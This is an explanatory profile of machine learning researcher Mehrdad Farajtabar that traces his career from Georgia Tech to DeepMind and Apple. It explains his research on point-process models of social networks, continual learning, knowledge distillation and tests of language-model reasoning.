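# Mehrdad Farajtabar: career and research from Georgia Tech to Apple

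## Career, posts and collaborators

Mehrdad Farajtabar is a machine learning researcher at Apple. He received his doctorate from the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in 2018, worked for four years at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, and moved to Apple in August 2022. Outside the field, he is known mostly for two papers about the limits of reasoning in language models, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) and *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He is the last of six authors on each.

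A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, that developers adjust using examples. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues call these "Large Reasoning Models" in *The Illusion of Thinking*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. A paper's senior author is the one listed last, who by convention in this field usually led or supervised the work.

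Because of that convention, the order of names on his papers is a rough record of his career. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning venues, lists 43 entries from 2011 to 2025 on its page *Farajtabar, Mehrdad*. He is first author on nine of them, the latest from 2020, and last author on five, the earliest from 2022. So the papers that made him well known come from the years in which he mostly supervised. A longer list on the site CSAuthors, *Mehrdad Farajtabar*, has at least 87 items, but many papers appear twice, as a preprint (a version that authors post before a journal or conference accepts it) and in the proceedings.

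### Education and internships

Farajtabar earned a bachelor's in software engineering in 2009 and a master's in artificial intelligence in 2011, both at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The years come from *Mehrdad Farajtabar*, a page on The Org, a site that collects staff profiles and organisation charts. His speaker biography for *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning of Neural Networks*, a talk from his DeepMind period, lists the same degrees without years. His earliest papers deal with image classification and semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Hamid Rabiee and Amirreza Shaban co-authored both of the early papers in ML Anthology, from 2011 and 2013.

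Farajtabar did his doctorate at Georgia Tech from 2013 to 2018. His own biography gives the field as computational science and engineering, while The Org, an aggregator and so a weaker source, lists computer science. The university's record of his thesis, *Point process modeling and optimization of social networks* (Farajtabar, 2018), lists Hongyuan Zha and Le Song as advisors and is dated 5 April 2018. The thesis applies temporal point processes, which are probability models of when events happen in continuous time, to what people do on social media. Papers such as *Shaping Social Activity by Incentivizing Users* (2014), *COEVOLVE* (2015) and *Fake News Mitigation via Point Process Based Intervention* (2017) belong to the same line of work. Zha co-authored 13 of Farajtabar's 43 entries in ML Anthology, and Song co-authored nine. Farajtabar worked with Zha again on *Learning to Incentivize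 Other Learning Agents* (2020), when he was already at DeepMind.

He also did four internships before his first permanent post. The Org lists him as a software engineering intern at Google in 2013, then as a research intern at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany in 2015, at Microsoft in 2016 and at DeepMind in late 2017. It is the only source for the Google and Microsoft internships. Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* confirms that he was in Krishna Gummadi's group at the institute, but not the year. His publications offer only indirect support for the DeepMind internship. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (2018), written with Yinlam Chow and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, concerns how to estimate the performance of one decision rule from data that another rule produced. It is the only one of his ML Anthology entries from 2014 to 2019 with neither Zha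 nor Song as a co-author. A new subject and new co-authors are what one would expect just after an internship, but they don't prove that it was at DeepMind.

### DeepMind, 2018 to 2022

Farajtabar joined DeepMind as a research scientist in September 2018 and left in August 2022. The months again come from The Org. His talk biography confirms the employer and title. The CV of Iman Mirzadeh, his most frequent co-author in later years, shows that Farajtabar hosted an intern there from August to December 2021.

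In that biography he lists his interests as continual learning (training one network on a series of tasks), learning from data whose make-up shifts over time, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Most of his better-known DeepMind papers are on continual learning. A network that learns a new task tends to get worse at earlier ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2020) and *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) both address it. He moved from first author on the earlier paper to senior author on the later one. In these years he wrote at least six papers with Razvan Pascanu and at least four with Dilan Gorur.

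### Apple and the present role

The Org is also the only source for the month he moved to Apple, August 2022, but his publications are consistent with that date. By 2023 he was writing papers with Apple researchers Fartash Faghri, Hadi Pouransari and Oncel Tuzel. His Apple papers fall into three groups: more efficient ways to run and train models, such as *LLM in a flash* (2023) and *ReLU Strikes Back* (2024); training that keeps models up to date as data change, such as *TiC-CLIP* (2024); and the tests of reasoning.

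Sources differ on Farajtabar's exact title at Apple. The Org lists him as "Research Scientist and Team Lead", while a profile circulating in June 2026 calls him a senior research manager who leads a team working on reasoning and planning in language models. Both say he leads a team, and the second title could be a later rank. Apple's conference pages name its researchers without job titles, so they can't be used to confirm his.

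Farajtabar gave Apple's Expo Talk at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, on 2 December 2025, according to Apple's *Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) 2025* (2025). *Beyond Benchmarks*, the conference's own listing, names two speakers, Mirzadeh and Farajtabar. Its abstract repeats the reasoning papers' argument that scores on popular benchmarks can give a misleading sense of progress, because models may fail when someone changes the numbers in a problem or adds an irrelevant detail. Farajtabar was also an area chair that year, overseeing the review of a batch of submissions, and he sat with Samy Bengio and Tuzel on the advisory board of a workshop on updating large models.

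The newest first-hand evidence is Apple's *International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) 2026* (2026), a programme that the company published on 4 July 2026. It has him on three papers:

- *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models*, with ten researchers from the University of California, Berkeley
- *Compute When Worth It*, on controlling risk when a model reasons within a limited computing budget, with seven from Johns Hopkins University
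- *MemoryLLM*, on interpretable memory inside language models, with six colleagues from Apple

Apple prints affiliations after the names of outside authors but not after those of its own staff. It has also done this for a former employee, Vaishaal Shankar, whom the NeurIPS programme lists under Anthropic with a note that the work was done while Shankar was at Apple. Farajtabar's name has no such note on any of the three papers. This is good evidence that he was at Apple in early July 2026, the latest date for which there is a record of his employment.

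It is less clear where his team sits within Apple. The Decoder's *Apple seeks AI researchers for reasoning* reported that, after *The Illusion of Thinking* came out, Apple advertised a post on its MIND team in Seattle for a specialist in reasoning, planning, tool use and agents. This matches the subject of his team's work in the June 2026 profile, but doesn't establish that MIND is his team.

On 1 December 2025, the day before Farajtabar's NeurIPS talk, Apple (2025) announced a change in the management above its researchers. John Giannandrea, the senior vice president for machine learning and AI strategy, whose organisation included machine learning research, was stepping down. He would stay on as an adviser and retire in spring 2026. Amar Subramanya, who came from Microsoft after sixteen years at Google, became vice president of AI and took over machine learning research, Apple's own foundation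 models (the large general models behind its AI features), and AI safety and evaluation. His job is narrower than Giannandrea's, although Smith (2025), in *Meet Amar Subramanya, the 46-year-old Google and Microsoft veteran*, describes him as Giannandrea's successor. The rest of Giannandrea's organisation went to Sabih Khan and Eddy Cue. Subramanya reports to Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, so research moved into the organisation that builds Apple's operating systems. Seven months later Farajtabar, Bengio and Tuzel were still in Apple's conference programme.

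### Main collaborators

**Iman Mirzadeh** has worked with Farajtabar longer than anyone else now involved in the reasoning papers. He earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Tehran, then did his doctorate at Washington State University under Hassan Ghasemzadeh from August 2018 to August 2022. His first paper with Farajtabar, *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, on training a small network to copy a larger one, went online in 2019. He interned at DeepMind under Farajtabar in the second half of 2021. His dissertation, *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, addresses the problem Farajtabar was working on in the same years. Mirzadeh says he started at Apple in May 2023, nine months after Farajtabar.

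Mirzadeh's CV and ML Anthology together list thirteen papers he wrote with Farajtabar. On the four from 2020 and 2021, Mirzadeh is first author, Farajtabar second and Ghasemzadeh last, the usual pattern for a student with an outside collaborator. From *Wide Neural Networks* onwards, Farajtabar is usually last author. Mirzadeh is first author of *GSM-Symbolic* and shares the lead on *The Illusion of Thinking* with Parshin Shojaee. Shojaee did that work as an Apple intern, according to Apple's page for its 2025 workshop on reasoning and planning. In his CV, Mirzadeh gives his post as senior machine learning researcher in Apple's AI and machine learning organisation, but on his personal page he gives it as "Senior ML Research Engineer". The latest evidence for his post is the NeurIPS talk in December 2025.

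**Keivan Alizadeh**, who also publishes as Keivan Alizadeh Vahid, first appears as a collaborator during Farajtabar's years at Apple. He is the first author of *LLM in a flash*, on running a language model that is too large for a device's working memory, and the second author of *ReLU Strikes Back*. He also co-wrote both reasoning papers, so he and Mirzadeh both contributed to the group's work on efficiency and on reasoning. Apple still listed him among its own authors in December 2025, the latest evidence of his employment there.

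**Samy Bengio** is the most senior of the four. In the early 2000s he worked at the Swiss research institute IDIAP, where he co-wrote Torch, a widely used open-source machine learning library. He joined Google in 2007 and later led its Google Brain team. He left in spring 2021 amid turmoil in Google's AI research department, and Apple hired him within days. Reuters' *Apple hires ex-Google AI scientist who resigned after colleagues' firings* (2021) cites two people who expected him to lead a new AI research unit under Giannandrea. ICLR's *Samy Bengio*, a speaker's biography from another large machine learning conference, lists him as senior director of machine learning research since 2021.

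He shares only two of the 43 entries with Farajtabar, but they are *GSM-Symbolic* and *The Illusion of Thinking*. On both he is listed second to last, directly before Farajtabar. A second senior figure often takes that position, although author order doesn't show who reports to whom. In July 2026 Apple still listed him as a speaker on reasoning, with the same invited talk, *Reasoning with LLMs: Challenges and Opportunities*, at three ICML workshops.

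**Oncel Tuzel**, by contrast, has written many papers with Farajtabar, but only one on reasoning, *GSM-Symbolic*. ML Anthology has twelve entries with both names, or nine distinct works if workshop versions of later papers are not counted. Most are about models that process images, including *TiC-CLIP* and *SAM-CLIP*, which merges two large vision models into one. Tuzel also co-wrote *ReLU Strikes Back*, but not *The Illusion of Thinking*. Apple's programme of July 2026 lists Tuzel, without an outside affiliation, on a paper about teaching language models to write faithful summaries.

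The table sets out the career by period. Years in brackets are those in which a paper first appeared.

| Period | Institution | Subject | Main papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| to 2011 | Sharif University of Technology | Learning from few labelled examples | *Manifold Coarse Graining for Online Semi-Supervised Learning* (2011) |
| 2013–2018 | Georgia Tech | Events in social networks | *Shaping Social Activity by Incentivizing Users* (2014); *COEVOLVE* (2015); *Fake News Mitigation* (2017) |
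| September 2018 – August 2022 | DeepMind | Continual learning and forgetting; small networks that copy large ones | *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019); *Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2019); *Wide Neural Networks* (2021) |
| since August 2022 | Apple | Cheaper models; keeping models up to date; tests of reasoning | *LLM in a flash* (2023); *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023); *TiC-CLIP* (2023); *GSM-Symbolic* (2024); *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) |

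## Georgia Tech: mathematical models of events in social networks

At Georgia Tech, Farajtabar studied records of when people do things online, such as posting, reposting or following someone. He divides his 2018 thesis into modelling, optimization and inference. The modelling part describes how posts spread through a changing network. The optimization part covers whom to encourage, and how much, to bring activity in the network to a chosen level. The inference part covers learning to imitate event data without first choosing a formula for it.

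### Point processes and their intensity

The temporal point processes in his thesis use the exact time of each event. Counting events per hour or per day instead would make the results depend on the interval chosen.

Researchers usually describe a point process by its intensity, the expected rate of events at a given moment in view of everything that has happened before. At an intensity of three events an hour, the chance of an event in the next second is about 1 in 1,200. In a Poisson process the intensity doesn't depend on past events. In a Hawkes process each event raises the intensity for a while, so events come in clusters. For the users of a social network, the rule is:

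> rate of user *u* = base rate of *u* + the sum, over all past events, of (influence of the event's author on *u*) × e^(−ω × time since the event)

The base rate covers what users do spontaneously or because of something outside the network. The sum covers their reactions to events, including their own earlier ones. ω sets how fast each boost fades. If ω is 0.1 per minute, a boost loses almost two thirds of its size in ten minutes. The average number of events that one event directly triggers in user *u* is the influence divided by ω, so with the same ω, an influence of 0.04 per minute gives 0.4 events. Researchers fit the model by finding the base rates and influences that make the recorded events most probable.

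### Modelling: posts and follower links

*COEVOLVE* (Farajtabar, Wang and colleagues, 2015) combines the spread of posts and the growth of the follower network in one model. Most earlier models of how posts spread took the network as given, and most models of network growth left out the posts. There was good reason to join the two processes, because earlier studies had attributed about 24% of new links on the site Yahoo! Meme, and 42% on Twitter, to posts that other users had passed along. A longer journal version was published in 2017 (Farajtabar, Wang and colleagues, 2017).

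Their example is a user called Jacob, who at first sees David's posts only because people he follows repost them. After a few of these, Jacob decides to follow David, whose next post reaches him directly. The model has two rates for each such pair:

- The rate at which Jacob reposts David's material rises each time someone Jacob follows posts or reposts it, and then decays. The size of the rise depends on David.
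- The rate at which Jacob starts to follow David has a base level plus a decaying boost from each of the same exposures. It drops to zero once the link exists.

A new link adds David to the people whose posts raise Jacob's repost rate, so each process changes the other.

The Twitter data cover ten days in September 2012 and contain 221,201 tweets by 5,567 users, 101,465 retweets by followers of the tracked users, and 219,134 new links. Farajtabar and colleagues fitted the model to the first 85% of the events and tested it on the rest. For each new link in the test period, the model predicted whom the user had just followed. With 80,000 training events, it ranked the right account first 2.5 times as often as two earlier methods. One estimated how often a retweet leads to a follow, and the other combined simple habits such as following a friend's friend. COEVOLVE was also better at predicting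 who would post next than a Hawkes model that used a snapshot of the network.

The model needs a lot of data, however. In tests on a simulated network of 400 users, estimates of the known parameters had an average error between 10% and 25% with 50,000 events, but between 71% and 86% with 10,000. The Twitter data had no record of people unfollowing each other, so the tested version only adds links.

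As a further check, the authors compared the gaps between real events with those that the fitted model implies. The two matched closely, which they took as evidence that a Hawkes process is the right model. The match is good evidence about timing but weaker evidence about influence. If two people read the same news site and post about the same stories, one usually a few minutes after the other, the first can appear to be prompting the second. This may not matter for prediction, but it does matter to someone who wants to pay the first person to post more.

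### Optimization: whom to encourage

*Shaping Social Activity by Incentivizing Users* (Farajtabar, Du and colleagues, 2014) used a Hawkes model for that kind of decision. It assumed that a platform can raise users' base rates with money or credits, but can't directly change how users react to each other.

Suppose each post by user 1 triggers an average of 0.4 posts by user 2, and each post by user 2 triggers an average of 0.2 posts by user 1. If user 1 makes one extra spontaneous post an hour, user 2 responds with 0.4 posts, user 1 responds to those with 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, user 2 responds to those with 0.032, and so on. The total is (1 + 0.4) / (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 1.4 / 0.92, or about 1.52 extra posts an hour. If user 2 makes the spontaneous post instead, the total is 1.2 / 0.92, or about 1.30. If an extra spontaneous post costs the same from either user and the aim is to maximize posts, the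 money should go to user 1.

In a larger network the sum becomes a matrix formula. The matrix Γ lists the average number of posts that one post by each user directly triggers from every other user. As long as chains of reactions die out, the long-run average rates are (I − Γ)⁻¹ times the base rates, where I is the identity matrix. The main theorem of Farajtabar and colleagues gives a similar formula for any moment before activity has settled, so a planner can ask, for example, how to get a group to use a service twice a week after one month. In both formulas average activity is proportional to the base rates. Finding the best way to spend a budget is therefore a convex problem, in which a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall. The goal can be to maximize total activity up to a cap for each user, to raise the activity of the least active user, or to bring groups of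 users to set levels.

The data came from 60,000 Twitter users, who used link-shortening services about 7.5 million times between January and September 2009. Farajtabar and his coauthors ran their method on the full network to show that it could handle that many users, and scored those results only with the model's own formula. By that score, their plan gave the least active user 0.86 more uses a month than the best simple rule did. They multiplied this by 60,000 to get 51,840 extra uses a month, "at least in theory". The multiplication isn't justified, because a higher minimum doesn't determine how much everyone else gains.

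They tested the method against real events using data from 2,241 active users. They split the eight months into five-day periods, learned the influences from one period and computed the ideal base rates. Then they ranked the other periods by how close the users' actual base rates came to the ideal, and again by how well the network did on the goal. If the method works, the two rankings should agree. For total activity, the method put about ten percentage points more pairs of periods in the right order than a rule that favours users with many connections. A rule that favoured the most active users did poorly, so the most active users in these data were not necessarily the most influential.

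A planner may also want to give incentives to fewer people. Adding a penalty for spreading the budget widely cut the number of users who received incentives from 2,101 to 137 and the spending from 0.5 to 0.13 units. Total activity under the model fell much less, from 0.69 to 0.54.

These results are only limited evidence of how a real campaign would perform. The formula and the simulations both rely on the fitted model being correct. They can show that the optimizer works, how large the gain would be if the model were right, and how much the outcome would vary by chance. They can't reveal a mistake in the model, because the model also generates the outcomes. The test on other periods uses real events, but nobody had paid those users to post. If well-connected people post more than usual over five days, the reason may just be that there is a lot of news and everyone is posting more. A paid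 post might also draw fewer reactions than a spontaneous one, and data without any payments can't show whether it does. Farajtabar and colleagues wrote that a real intervention would have been the most interesting test, but was very hard to carry out.

### Optimization: decisions in stages

The 2014 method sets the incentives once. In *Multistage Campaigning in Social Networks*, Farajtabar, Ye and colleagues (2016) divided a campaign into stages and let the planner decide again at each one. Their example is an advertising campaign for a phone, meant to reach the followers of four users. In the first stage, most of the budget goes to Sophie, because she influences Bob, who influences Jacob. But Jacob is travelling and posts nothing, so the campaign doesn't reach his followers. A planner who looks at the results can give Jacob most of the next stage's budget, which isn't possible with a plan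 fixed at the start.

When boosts fade exponentially, such a planner can summarize the network's whole history in one number per user, the combined remaining size of all past boosts. At each stage, the algorithm replaces the uncertain future with its average and computes the best plan for all remaining stages. It carries out only the first step, then plans again from what actually happened. This approximates the exact solution, which takes too much computation.

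In simulations with 300 users and six stages, replanning produced about 20 more exposures per user than a plan fixed in advance, with the same budget. Each post about the campaign by the user, or by someone the user follows, counts as one exposure. The paper calls this difference between the two plans the value of information. It also uses MemeTracker, a nine-month record of links between websites, to predict which of two news topics would do better on the campaign's goal. For total exposure, the predictions were right 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This again tested prediction, on topics that no one was steering. *Cheshire* (2017), which credits Farajtabar and colleagues with the first study of activity shaping, took replanning further with an online algorithm that adjusts incentives as events arrive.

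*Fake News Mitigation via Point Process Based Intervention* (Farajtabar, Yang and colleagues, 2017) applies the staged approach to two simultaneous campaigns, one spreading a false story and the other true news. The planner controls only the second. It earns a reward either when people who see more of the false story also see more of the true one, or when the number of exposures to each is nearly equal. Using reinforcement learning, the program estimates the future reward of a situation from how often each user has recently shared each kind of story, then chooses the incentives with the highest sum of immediate and estimated future reward. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

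In simulated networks of 300 users, this earned roughly 20% more reward than spending the same budget at random. The advantage shrank as the networks became denser, because it matters less who posts when more users follow each other.

Farajtabar and his co-authors then ran what they believed was the first live experiment of this kind. Five Twitter accounts posted about machine learning at random times for two months in late 2016 and gathered a network of 1,894 real users. Two of the accounts then represented the fake news source and kept posting at random times, while an algorithm set the posting rates of the other three. Each of four methods ran for ten stages of twelve hours, and the new method performed best on both goals. For the second goal, it reduced the gap between the two kinds of exposure to about 2.6 per user.

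This is the strongest evidence in the series, because real people reacted to posts that a planner had scheduled, but the trial was small. The winning method posted more by day than by night while its rivals did the opposite, and Farajtabar and colleagues say this may be one reason it won. The experiment changed only the posting rates of accounts the researchers controlled, so it didn't test whether incentives make ordinary users post more. It also involved no fake news, and the researchers acknowledge that content may affect how a story spreads and that they didn't measure any reduction in fake news. Their model couldn't have predicted a reduction, because in it the true story has no effect on how often people share the false one.

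*Combating Fake News* (2019), a survey of the field, raises the more practical objection that a platform could simply remove a story it has identified as false and show the true one to the people who saw it. Farajtabar and colleagues had argued that flagging stories needs slow and costly human checks, may violate civil rights, and invites people to report true news as false. Their method avoids the problems of removal, but it still requires false posts to be identified before it can count exposures to them.

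### Inference: generating events without an intensity

The work described so far depends on a formula for the intensity, and a wrong formula can give bad results. Xiao, Farajtabar and colleagues (2017) removed the need for one in *Wasserstein Learning of Deep Generative Point Process Models*. Shuai Xiao and Farajtabar contributed equally to the paper.

Their method trains two neural networks against each other, a generator and a critic. The generator takes a random sequence of events from a Poisson process and shifts the times to make it look like real data. The critic gives each sequence a score and is trained to maximize the gap between the average scores of real and generated sequences, while the generator is trained to reduce that gap.

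For this to work, the critic's scores for two sequences must differ by no more than the distance between the sequences. That distance is the sum of the time differences between events matched in order, plus the time from each leftover event to the end of the observation period. Over 15 hours, for example, the distance between a sequence with events at hours 2 and 5 and one with events at hours 3, 5 and 9 is 1 + 0 + (15 − 9) = 7. With the scores limited in this way, the largest gap the critic can find between the average scores of real and generated sequences approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average change needed to turn the generated sequences into the real ones.

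Xiao and colleagues compared the generator with four models that they fitted in the usual way, by making the recorded events as probable as possible. The table shows the error in the average event rate over time, so lower is better. In the first four rows, one of the fitted models has the same form as the process that produced the data.

| Data | Best of the four fitted models | Wasserstein generator |
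|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Poisson with varying rate | 0.110 | 0.136 |
| Simulated, Hawkes | 0.019 | 0.860 |
| Simulated, each event lowers the rate | 0.006 | 0.302 |
| Simulated, neural network | 0.341 | 0.144 |
| Hospital visits | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Phrases spreading online | 0.701 | 0.351 |
| Citations of papers | 1.089 | 0.849 |
| Stock trades | 0.347 | 0.303 |

The generator is usually less accurate than a model of the right form, but it is the most accurate when the right form is unknown, as with the real data. It also had the lowest error on four mixtures of simulated processes, where a single formula fits badly. The paper claims that the generator beats every model of the wrong form, but in its own results for the Hawkes data, a neural network fitted in the usual way had an error of 0.414, about half the generator's.

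The results on real data are also limited because they cover only the average rate of events. As the paper notes, a simple Poisson model can match that rate well and still miss how events depend on each other. The paper reports a second test that checks this dependence, but only for the simulated data.

The generator also can't replace the Hawkes model in planning a campaign, because it produces times without users attached and has no base rates for a planner to raise. It is useful for producing realistic sequences, though mathematicians are still working on how to judge them. *Wasserstein convergence rates for empirical measures of point processes* (2026) bounds the error from having only a limited sample of sequences, which may help measure how close a trained generator is to the real process.

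## DeepMind and Apple: experiments on forgetting and on cheaper models

At DeepMind and later at Apple, Farajtabar and his co-authors mostly experimented on neural networks instead of analysing records of human behaviour. They could train the same network twice, changing one thing between runs, and compare the results. This was not possible with the Twitter users of 2009. Their claims about cause and effect are therefore easier to test, although many of the experiments used small networks and simple images.

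### Continual learning and catastrophic forgetting

In continual learning, a network can't go back to the data from earlier tasks. If it learns to read upright digits and then trains only on rotated ones, it can get worse at upright digits, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The network can learn both skills if it trains on them together, so the cause isn't a lack of capacity.

Forgetting comes from the way networks train. At each step, the training program calculates which small change to the parameters would reduce the error fastest, and makes it. The calculation uses only the current examples, so a step that helps with the new task can make the network less accurate on an old one.

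Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, proposed removing the harmful part of each step:

1. After training on a task, take a sample of its examples. For each one, compute the direction in which a change to the parameters would most alter the network's output for the correct answer.
2. Remove the overlap between these directions, so that they are all at right angles to each other, and store them.
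3. During training on the next task, compute the usual update and subtract the part of it that lies along each stored direction.
4. Apply what is left.

Suppose a network has only two parameters, the stored direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the proposed update is (1, 2). The overlap is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so the part to remove is 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). This leaves (−0.32, 0.24). Its overlap with the stored direction is −0.192 + 0.192 = 0, so the old output stays the same to first order, and any remaining change is negligible if the step is small enough.

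The corrected update still reduces the error on the new task, but in this example only by about 3% as much as the original update would have. With two parameters and one stored direction, the update can move only along a single line. A network with tens of thousands of parameters and a few hundred stored directions can still move in many directions.

Farajtabar and his coauthors tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in three series of five tasks. In Permuted MNIST, each task shuffles the pixels in a different fixed order. In Rotated MNIST, each task rotates the digits by another 10 degrees, and in Split MNIST, each task has two new digits. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the first task after training on all five.

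| Method | Permuted | Rotated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, one task after another | 60.6 | 62.9 | 88.2 |
| EWC: penalize changes to parameters that mattered for old tasks | 64.5 | 61.9 | 90.2 |
| A-GEM: keep some old examples and avoid updates that raise the error on them | 85.5 | 72.6 | 92.9 |
| Orthogonal Gradient Descent | 79.5 | 75.6 | 98.6 |
| Training with access to all earlier data | 93.2 | 92.1 | 99.6 |

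Orthogonal Gradient Descent did much better than plain training and almost eliminated forgetting on Split MNIST. On the other two series, it performed about as well as A-GEM, and both remained well below a network with access to all the data. Every method did badly when tasks were very different, such as when the digits were rotated by more than 90 degrees. Orthogonal Gradient Descent also needs small steps, because the stored directions are accurate only near the parameters where they were computed.

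The method's main drawback is the memory it needs. The researchers stored 200 directions per task, and each direction has one number for every parameter. Their network had about 90,000 parameters, so each task required 18 million numbers, over a hundred times as many as in 200 MNIST images. In a test with two rotated tasks, storing more directions raised accuracy on the first task from 76.4% with 20 directions to 82.9% with 200 and 87.1% with 2,000. The method's advantage is that nobody has to keep the old data, which may be private.

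Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama later proved in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2020) that orthogonal gradient descent resists forgetting in an idealized setting, where networks are so wide that they behave almost like linear models. In real networks the relevant directions shift during training, and Bennani and colleagues found that this affects how well the method works.

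### Three studies of why networks forget

Farajtabar then worked with Iman Mirzadeh and Razvan Pascanu on what makes a network forget more or less in the first place. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, asked whether ordinary training settings make a difference. They started from an approximate limit on how much the error on an old task can rise:

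> rise in error ≤ ½ × (sharpest curvature of the error around the old solution) × (distance the parameters move)²

If the error surface around the old solution is flat, the parameters can move further before performance suffers. The researchers therefore chose settings known to produce flat solutions or keep the parameters from moving far: small batches of examples, a high initial learning rate (step size) that falls after each task, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

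In an experiment with two tasks, average forgetting was 19.4 with ordinary settings for both tasks and 1.6 with the new settings for both. It was 4.8 when only the first task used the new settings and 12.5 when only the second did. How the network learned the first task therefore mattered more than how it learned the second, as one would expect if flat solutions protect old skills. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the settings may also help in other ways.

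The second study, *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2020), compared training on tasks one after another with training on them together. The researchers trained a network on one task and made two copies, then trained one copy on only the second task and the other on both tasks. They then measured the error at points along straight lines between the resulting sets of parameters.

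The error stayed low along the line from the joint solution to each sequential solution, but rose along the line between the two sequential solutions. Distance alone couldn't explain this, because after five tasks the sequential solution was closer than the joint one to the original solution for task 1, yet did worse on that task. The low-error lines also depended on a shared starting point and on tasks that had something in common.

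Mirzadeh and colleagues turned this finding into a training method, MC-SGD, which keeps one old example per class per task and penalizes high error along the connecting lines. The next table combines the main results of the two studies, given as average accuracy over 20 tasks, in per cent. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and the split version has five classes per task.

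| Method | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 44.4 | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| Replay of a few old examples | 72.4 | 69.2 | 46.9 |
| Improved training settings | 80.1 | 70.8 | 59.9 |
| MC-SGD | 85.3 | 82.3 | 63.3 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 89.5 | 89.8 | 68.8 |

Surprisingly, better settings alone beat replay, a method designed for the problem. But replay can still be useful, because one can combine it with those settings, and MC-SGD itself relies on stored examples.

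The third study, *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021), changed the network instead of the training. It varied the width, or number of units in each layer. On Rotated MNIST, going from 32 to 2,048 units per layer cut forgetting of the first task from 62 to 48 percentage points. On Split CIFAR-100, making the network eight times as wide cut forgetting from 42 to 31 points. Adding layers didn't reduce forgetting and sometimes increased it.

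Wider networks also learned each new task at least as well as narrower ones, so learning less doesn't explain why they forgot less. One possible explanation is that the updates for different tasks were closer to being at right angles in wider networks. Width seems to provide some of the separation between updates that Farajtabar's earlier method, Orthogonal Gradient Descent, enforces.

Other researchers have found a weaker effect, or none. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), forgetting barely depended on width in three types of network. This may be because those networks trained for 30 passes over the data per task, compared with five in the study by Mirzadeh and colleagues. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that training to high accuracy increases forgetting, because a network that has learned a task better has more accuracy to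 lose. It also concludes that networks in practical use aren't wide enough for the theoretical explanation to apply, since their parameters still change a lot during training. The 2021 result is therefore good evidence about small networks after short training, but not a general rule.

### Continual learning with language models

These benchmarks use tasks chosen in advance, with clear boundaries between them. Language models, however, go out of date as the web gradually changes. In *TiC-LM* (2025), Li, Armandpour and nine colleagues, including Farajtabar, built a test of this problem from 114 monthly collections of web pages, dating from May 2013 to July 2024. They gave each model one month of pages at a time and compared many ways of updating it against training a new model from scratch about every two years.

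In the best general recipe, half of each month's training text came from that month and half from earlier months, and the maximum learning rate fell over time. With models of 3 billion parameters, this nearly matched or beat retraining on general web text while using 2.6 times less computation. Penalties such as EWC reduced forgetting much less.

Old data didn't always help, though. It improved predictions of documentation for NumPy, a software library older than any of the web pages, but worsened them for PyTorch, which came out in 2016. Recent text is more useful for such pages. Li and colleagues found no method that beat retraining on every test.

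Replay requires keeping old data, which Orthogonal Gradient Descent was designed to avoid. But at this scale, Orthogonal Gradient Descent would need a lot of storage. For a model with 3 billion parameters, storing 200 directions for each month of data would take 600 billion numbers, or 1.2 terabytes at two bytes each. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) also describes the method as resource-intensive, and notes that later work uses compressed approximations of the stored directions. Researchers are still extending the method, for example in *ONG* (2025), which combines it with the natural gradient, another way of choosing updates.

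Older rankings of methods may also be unreliable. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) compares five standard methods while varying how much of the network is trained, from the last block of layers to the whole network. It argues that a method may look better than the others only because of how much of the network was trained.

### Teaching a small network through a mid-sized one

Farajtabar's first paper with Mirzadeh was about a different problem, that accurate networks are often too large for phones. One solution is knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from a large "teacher". The student trains on both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. If the teacher gives a photo of a cat a 10% chance of being a dog and almost no chance of being a truck, the student learns that cats look more like dogs than like trucks.

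In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) found that as the teacher model grew, the student model first improved and then got worse. They suggest that a very large teacher may be too complex for a small student to copy. It also assigns higher probabilities to its top answers, so its outputs contain less information about the alternatives.

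They added a "teacher assistant" of intermediate size, which learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, a student with two convolutional layers reached 70.16% accuracy without a teacher, 72.57% with a ten-layer teacher and 73.51% with a four-layer assistant between them. On the much larger ImageNet collection, with another type of network, the corresponding accuracies were 65.20%, 66.60% and 67.36%.

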